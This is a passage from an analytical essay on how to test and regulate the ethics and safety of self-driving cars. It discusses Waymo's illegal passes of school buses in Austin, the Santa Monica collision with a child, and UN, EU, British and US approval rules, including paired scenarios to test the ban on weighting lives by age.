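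None of this could come up in a car park with a cooperative bus driver, no impatient traffic and engineers standing nearby. A more complete test would have real remote assistants answer questions during ordinary shifts, without knowing which vehicles were in a trial. Test drivers would pass the bus on a closed road while the automated vehicle waited, and the testers would record what the assistant could see, how long the answer took and whether it was right. If vehicles asked for help in 1% of encounters with school buses and assistants wrongly cleared them in 5% of those, the assistants' errors alone would cause one illegal pass in every 2,000 encounters, however good the driving software was.

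A designer could also change how the vehicle responds to the remote assistant's answer. If its cameras still detected an extended stop arm, it could keep waiting and ask a second person. The vehicle would occasionally wait a long time behind a broken bus, but that is much less serious than driving past children. The issue goes beyond one assistant's mistake, and School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about how companies use remote assistance.

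### How to read the later violations

The violations continued for at least two more months. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports one on March 25, which the NTSB added to its investigation. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for any of the Austin cases. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who specializes in the safety of automated vehicles, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

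On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA keeps the total confidential and quotes Waymo's reply that its vehicles "have received no citations since March".

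Most of the incidents came after the fix, but how much that counts against the fix depends on how long each period was. If there had been 10 incidents in the two months before the fix and 12 in the ten months after, most would have come later, yet the monthly rate would have dropped from 5 to 1.2. The fix did not end the problem, but outsiders cannot tell how much it helped without knowing the total number of incidents and how many buses the vehicles met.

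Waymo's reply has a similar weakness. Schools are closed for much of the summer, and a citation requires someone to record the vehicle passing the bus. The Austin district has cameras on all its buses, but Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that there are probably other cases in places where buses have no cameras.

Human drivers set a low standard for comparison. The district still records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, and Education Week (2026) notes that some of the videos show human drivers passing buses alongside automated vehicles. Waymo may well be right that its vehicles pass buses less often per encounter. But a police officer for the district told the Texas Tribune that people who get a ticket tend not to do it again, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". Unlike one driver's bad habit, a fault in shared software can appear anywhere in the fleet until someone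 corrects it.

### A child in Santa Monica

Eleven days after the pass on East Oltorf Street, a Waymo vehicle hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes videos of the collision. At about 8:30 a.m., five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and the large SUV in front. The empty Waymo vehicle was traveling at 17 mph. It braked but struck her near its right headlight. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

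Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the vehicle detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's peer-reviewed simulation model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

If the model is right, the difference between 14 mph and 6 mph matters because the chance of serious injury is about 20% at the higher speed and 8% at the lower, according to the injury formula that Ramesh and colleagues used in their pedestrian tests. The formula is not specific to children, so these figures are only a rough guide.

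The speeds also allow an estimate of where the advantage came from. A vehicle that slows from v₀ to v₁ with deceleration a covers

(v₀² − v₁²) / (2a).

If both braked at 8 m/s², an assumed figure for hard braking, the Waymo vehicle braked for about 3.2 meters before impact and the modeled driver for about 1.2. A car at 17 mph covers the 2-meter difference in roughly a quarter of a second, so Waymo's claim implies that its software began braking about that much sooner than an attentive person would have. This is plausible because software does not have to move a foot to the brake pedal.

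### The speed a careful driver would have chosen

The comparison can't settle whether the vehicle drove well because it starts too late. "The same situation" presumably means that the modeled driver was also going 17 mph when the girl appeared, so the model tests how quickly that driver reacts but not whether a careful person would have been going that fast.

Koopman makes this objection in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, arguing that a careful and competent driver would have responded to the risk of the setting before any child appeared. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby during drop-off. NHTSA is investigating whether the vehicle showed appropriate caution given these conditions. The speed limit was 25 mph, so 17 mph was legal, but the collision happened only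 about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph zone, a distance that a car at 17 mph covers in 1.6 seconds.

For Waymo's modeled driver, a small change in starting speed makes a large difference to the result, even when reaction time and braking (8 m/s²) stay the same.

| Speed when the child appears | What happens |
|---|---|
| 17 mph | Impact at about 14 mph (Waymo's figure) |
| 15 mph | Impact at about 8 to 10 mph, if the driver takes 0.5 to 1 second to start braking |
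| 12 mph | The car stops before reaching her, if the driver takes more than 0.3 seconds |

A slower reaction helps in the last row because Waymo's figure of 14 mph determines how far the driver was from the girl for any given reaction time, and a slower reaction implies a greater starting distance. The calculation also ignores her movement while the car approaches. Still, at 12 mph, probably neither an ordinary attentive driver nor Waymo's software would have hit her.

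This does not prove that 12 mph was the right speed. Driving 50 meters at 12 mph instead of 17 takes less than three seconds longer, which seems a small delay beside a school at drop-off. But a vehicle that slowed that much for every parked car in the city would delay its passengers and everyone behind. Deciding how much time to give up for a child who is probably not there is the same kind of problem as deciding how long to wait behind a cyclist. A simulated human driver can help answer it only if the simulation also models how the driver chooses a speed.

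Waymo has since introduced a newer model of a human driver, ReD, which can assess thousands of scenarios automatically. Waymo (2026) presents ReD as a model of collision avoidance and says it could be extended to cover adaptive driver behavior. To answer Koopman's objection, that extension would have to include slowing down in anticipation. Researchers could fit the model to the speeds of drivers passing the same school at the same hour, though they would have to decide whether the standard is the average driver or a particularly careful one.

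Thornton, Lewis and colleagues (2018), in *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, designed a speed controller for a crosswalk that the vehicle cannot fully see. The software estimates the probability that someone is about to cross and adjusts the vehicle's speed to balance safety, legality and mobility, so the vehicle can slow down for a pedestrian it has not detected.

NHTSA has asked Waymo for the evidence that would show how its vehicles handle this. The agency's questions, which Waymo reproduced in its reply, cover how the company maps school zones, how often its vehicles drive through them, and every simulation related to the collision, including the criteria it used.

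A track could supply some of the same evidence. Testers would set up the school signs and the queue of cars, place child-sized dummies on the sidewalk and send the vehicle past. In most runs, no dummy should enter the road, because the test is meant to measure how fast the vehicle drives past when nothing happens.

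## What regulators ask for before a vehicle may drive itself

Before a vehicle goes on the road, European law requires its manufacturer to produce much of the evidence that NHTSA requested from Waymo after the collision. The United Nations has now agreed on a similar approach. Some of the rules are explicitly about ethics, but regulators have said little about how to test whether a vehicle follows them.

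### The UN regulations

A UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated vehicles on June 24, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The forum adopted two texts because countries regulate vehicles differently. The UN Regulation is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle, and these countries recognize one another's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation also suits countries such as the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

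As of early December 2026, the UN Regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on July 30, and it will take effect after six months unless more than one-fifth of them object. The Global Technical Regulation does not bind a country until that country writes it into its own rules, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A UN official quoted in Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) lists the US, China and the EU among those that have endorsed it.

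Manufacturers must test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads. They must also run an audited safety management system, monitor the vehicles in service and write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This approach suits a fast-changing technology, but two authorities could accept very different evidence. GlobalAutoRegs reports that guidance to help authorities interpret the rules is still a draft, with a vote expected in March.

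The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists no separate test of ethics. A manufacturer could still include a moral standard in its safety case. For example, it could claim that its planner never exceeds a stated risk to a cyclist and supply the simulation results, which would give the authority a specific claim to check.

### European type approval

The EU has had detailed rules since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers vehicles that drive themselves within a set area, along a set route or while parking. Under a small-series scheme, manufacturers can register up to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* lifts that limit first for automated valet parking.

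The 2022 regulation contains four requirements that are plainly moral:

- The vehicle must give the highest priority to protecting human life.
- When it cannot avoid putting one person or another at risk, it must not weigh people by personal characteristics.
- It must not subordinate the lives of people outside the vehicle to those of people inside.
- Its strategy for avoiding or softening a collision should take into account how vulnerable the road users are.

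Geisslinger's "selfish" planner, which minimized only the risk to the automated vehicle, would break the third rule. It is less clear how the rule applies to planners that count everyone's risk but weight it differently, because the regulation does not state how much extra risk a passenger must accept to protect a pedestrian.

Other moral choices are in the technical parameters. When a car, cyclist or pedestrian moves into the vehicle's path, the vehicle must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is at least

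v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2,

where v is the speed at which the two are closing, β is the expected braking, ρ is the delay before braking starts and τ is the time it takes to reach full braking. If a bus with standing passengers is closing on a car at 30 km/h, β is 2.4 m/s² and the threshold is 1.9 seconds. For a cyclist, β rises to 6 m/s² and the threshold falls to about 0.85 seconds. The bus therefore has to brake hard for a cyclist in some situations where it need not do so for a car, presumably because hard braking can throw standing passengers to the floor. That is a decision about how to share risk, although it appears in the regulation as a value for deceleration.

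Under another parameter, if a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. Because this measures only the speed lost, a vehicle that approaches slowly can fail even if it hits the pedestrian at a lower speed than one that passes. A vehicle that slows from 50 to 30 km/h would pass. On Waymo's figures, its vehicle in Santa Monica slowed by about 18 km/h, from 27 to just under 10, and would narrowly fail. The injury formula used by Ramesh and colleagues gives about a 32% chance of serious injury at 30 km/h and 8% at 10 km/h. A separate rule requires "anticipatory behaviour" around pedestrians who may be hidden, but sets no speed.

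### What the manufacturer has to prove

European approval authorities examine the manufacturer's safety case, audit its management system and conduct or witness physical tests. They cannot approve a vehicle based on simulation alone. The physical tests include pedestrians crossing at 5 km/h and cyclists at 15 km/h. Authorities choose the combinations of speed, target and position, which makes it harder for a developer to tune the software to a known test.

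The manufacturer must also show that the vehicle does not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each scenario that matters for safety. The regulation suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible overall target. By the rule of three, demonstrating that a vehicle meets that target through road driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each running ten hours a day, would need five and a half years. Much of the evidence for a new vehicle therefore has to come from simulation.

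After approval, manufacturers must report serious collisions immediately and send a yearly report on how the vehicles perform. If a vehicle illegally passed a school bus without hurting anyone, that would not count as a "critical occurrence", which requires a collision. The manufacturer would still have to cover it in the yearly report, which must show that the vehicles meet the performance requirements, including obeying traffic rules.

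### Making a simulation credible

A manufacturer that uses simulation as evidence has to show that the simulator is good enough for the purpose. The EU regulation sets out the work in some detail:

1. State what the simulator is for, which assumptions it makes and where they stop holding.
2. Check the code for mistakes and estimate the numerical errors.
3. Vary the inputs to find out which of them affect the results most.
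4. Run matching scenarios in simulation and in the real world, and compare measures such as position, detection rate and the moment braking starts.
5. Estimate the remaining uncertainty and add a safety margin to allow for it.

Suppose a vehicle must leave a cyclist at least 1.5 meters of space. On average, it passes 8 cm closer on the track than in matched simulations, and the standard deviation of this difference is 5 cm. Allowing for two standard deviations gives a margin of 8 + 2 × 5 = 18 cm, so the manufacturer should accept a simulation result only if the vehicle leaves at least 1.68 meters.

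The manufacturer must also keep every version of the simulator that it used to produce evidence, and be able to replay exactly any runs that contain random elements. Exact replay would be difficult in many CARLA set-ups. The authority reviews the documents and may run its own physical tests.

The weak point is that the manufacturer proposes the measures and justifies how closely simulation must match reality. A simulator's credibility also depends on what is being tested. One that predicts braking distances to within a few centimeters may still render children so crudely that the software recognizes them more or less often than it would on a street. Its results would be credible evidence about stopping but not about whether the vehicle treats children and adults alike. UN working groups are discussing virtual tests as an alternative to some physical ones, but according to GlobalAutoRegs,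 they have not agreed on the levels of credibility or the safety margins.

### A careful and competent driver in Britain

*Statement of safety principles* (2024), a section of the Automated Vehicles Act, requires the British government to write principles designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make the roads safer overall. The government put a draft out for consultation on June 17, 2026. It contains ten principles, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. BIBA (2026) says the final version should go before Parliament in 2027.

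The Department for Transport's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) divides careful driving into five themes: vehicle control, hazards, traffic rules, interaction with other road users and adapting to conditions. The standard is higher than the average driver's, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. The UN Regulation uses nearly the same benchmark. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete version of the benchmark for automated lane keeping, a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

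This benchmark has moral content, because a careful driver slows down outside a school and gives a cyclist room even if no collision would otherwise follow. Koopman objected that Waymo's Santa Monica comparison left out this kind of care.

It is much less useful once a crash is unavoidable, because people often react badly when they have only two seconds, as they did in the experiment by Samuel and colleagues.

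The department also reasons that if a vehicle behaves like a careful driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as careful drivers. That inference works better for people than for software. An examiner who sees someone handle a few junctions well can assume the person will show a good deal of common sense elsewhere. Software can handle the same junctions well and still have a fault that appears only in an unusual combination of traffic, as happened with the school buses in Austin. The government must assess the fleet's performance every year, which should catch some of the faults the initial test misses.

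### The United States and ISO 39003

US law has long relied on manufacturers to certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls, but it does not approve each new vehicle beforehand. California also requires permits. Its Department of Motor Vehicles authorizes testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, while its Public Utilities Commission licenses passenger services. These permits cover safety, legal compliance and operations, but they do not require a test of how a vehicle divides risk between people.

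If the US adopts the UN's Global Technical Regulation, manufacturers may have to prepare a safety case under federal rules too. US officials said in January 2026 that they intended to publish the draft for public comment, and any US rule could differ from it.

ISO 39003, published in 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization, offers guidance on ethical questions that designers of automated vehicles should consider in relation to road safety. It does not prescribe what the vehicle should do in a given situation, so a manufacturer could follow the guidance and still choose a poor moral standard. In testing, the guidance would mainly be useful for getting the manufacturer to write down its chosen moral standard and the reasons for it, so that testers have something to compare the vehicle's behavior with.

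### Putting the German ban to the test

In 2021, Germany followed its ethics commission's advice and banned automated vehicles, in its Road Traffic Act, from weighting lives differently based on personal characteristics. A closely similar EU rule says that in an unavoidable conflict between lives, the system "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics". The EU's minimum list of tests does not include one for this rule, but authorities may test any of the performance requirements, so they could add one without new legislation.

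An authority could begin with the documents, in which manufacturers have to list the variables the system senses and explain how each affects its behavior. If the planner receives only the label "pedestrian", with no estimate of age or sex, it has no direct way to weigh either. Checking the documents works for modular software, but an end-to-end system may respond to age without having a variable for it, so the authority also has to examine how the vehicle behaves.

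A paired scenario is the natural way to test whether a vehicle treats people differently by age. The vehicle is going too fast to stop, with a child in one possible path and an adult in the other. The tester runs the scene, swaps the child and the adult, and runs it again with everything else the same. A vehicle that ignores age steers the same way both times. Without the swap, the tester could mistake a habit of swerving right for a preference for sparing the person on the left.

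Suppose the tester runs 1,000 pairs and the vehicle's choice changes in 40 of them. Only these 40 pairs provide evidence about the direction of a preference. If the vehicle spares the child in 20 and the adult in 20, chance is a reasonable explanation. If it spares the child in 32 and the adult in 8, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven less than once in 5,000 such tests.

A vehicle may respond differently to a child than to an adult for reasons other than valuing the child's life more. A child is smaller and may be harder to detect. The software may also expect children to run, or estimate that the same impact would injure a child more severely. The tester can separate these explanations by changing the child's apparent age at different stages.

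| What the tester changes | What stays the same | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Only the age label given to the planner | Position, size, predicted movement and estimated injury | The planner weighs age |
| The figure's appearance in simulated camera images | Position and actual movement | Age affects detection, prediction or planning |
| The dummy on a test track | Position and actual movement, as nearly as possible | The effect also occurs with real sensors |

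A short adult would be a useful extra comparison, like the kneeling man in the Osnabrück experiment. If the vehicle treats the short adult like the child, height is a more likely cause than age.

Estimating injury raises a legal difficulty because, under the EU regulation, manufacturers are to consider vulnerability but not weigh personal characteristics. Treating a cyclist as more vulnerable than someone in a car fits both rules, because the difference comes from the lack of a car body. A planner that assumes an 80-year-old is more fragile than a 30-year-old is estimating likely harm, but also using age to decide whom to endanger. The safer reading is that the regulation bans this in unavoidable conflicts. Geisslinger and colleagues followed that reading by leaving age and gender out of their harm formula. A vehicle may still slow down near a playground, since no unavoidable conflict has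 arisen.

### What no difference would prove

If none of 1,000 pairs showed a difference, the rule of three would put the upper bound at about 0.3% of similar pairs. But the scenes might have been too easy to reveal a bias. If a planner overstates a child's risk by 5%, the error never changes its choice between paths with risks of 1.00 and 1.20. But if the risks are 1.00 and 1.03 and the child is on the first path, the planner counts that risk as 1.05 and the vehicle takes the second path instead.

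Random scenes seldom come this close to a tie. A better test would move one person in small steps until the vehicle changes its path, as Bulat and colleagues did with the gap between parked cars. The tester would then swap the child and the adult and check whether the path changes at a different point. Before trusting a null result, the tester should run the method on a planner with a deliberate 5% bias. If the method misses that bias, it could miss the same one in the manufacturer's software.

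A vehicle could also produce a null result because it always brakes in its lane and so never chooses between people. This behaviour satisfies the ban and may be a sensible policy, but the result does not show what the vehicle would do if an update allowed it to swerve. The result also covers only the characteristics tested, so a vehicle that ignores age and sex might still respond to a wheelchair or a pram.

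Software that noticed children half a second later than adults would endanger them even without weighting anyone's life differently. The general duty to avoid collisions covers this better than the ban on weighting does, but the European rules for valet parking leave a gap because the manufacturer specifies the size of the "smallest relevant object" to which the vehicle must react. The rules define this object as the smallest vulnerable road user the vehicle can detect. An authority should ask for the size in centimeters and compare it with that of a crawling toddler.

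Investigators would find it hard to check the ban after a real crash. The EU requires vehicles to record events such as the start of an emergency maneuver, with the time, place and software version, but not the alternative paths or the risk to each person on them. Without these, investigators may know that the vehicle swerved toward an adult but not whether a child's age affected the decision.

### A separate test of ethics

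The case against a separate ethics test is that safety and traffic law already require much of what people want from an ethical vehicle, such as avoiding pedestrians, anticipating hazards and obeying the rules. A regulator can measure these things without settling a dispute between utilitarians and their critics. An additional national test could also delay vehicles that would prevent injuries. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) reports that several respondents to an earlier call for evidence asked the government not to add to or duplicate the UN's requirements.

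A vehicle can meet an overall safety target and still shift risk onto one group. Suppose that, over the same number of overtaking maneuvers, human drivers seriously injure eight cyclists and four car occupants, while automated vehicles injure ten cyclists and one occupant. Total injuries fall from 12 to 11, so the automated vehicles are safer both overall and in the overtaking scenario, the more specific comparison that the EU requires. But cyclists are worse off, and it is unclear whether the rule against subordinating people outside the vehicle allows this.

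The aims of traffic law can also conflict. The EU requires vehicles to obey the rules of the road and avoid disrupting traffic. A vehicle behind Dubljević's stalled truck may be unable to do both. If a test checked only for legal violations, the vehicle would do best by waiting forever.

Some of the British respondents thought the proposed system relied too heavily on safety cases written by manufacturers, without enough independent scrutiny. That concern is stronger for moral requirements, because a manufacturer gains commercially from protecting its passengers, while people outside the vehicle are not its customers.

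A separate ethics certificate seems unnecessary, and it might encourage developers to treat ethics as separate from ordinary driving. Adding specific checks to the existing approval process would be better. Authorities could run paired scenarios to test compliance with the ban, publish their own set of conflicts between traffic rules, and require injury and risk figures for each kind of road user. Reporting figures by road user is clearly feasible, since the British consultation cites Waymo's claims of 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists than human drivers. Such a breakdown would expose a vehicle that made passengers safer at cyclists' expense.
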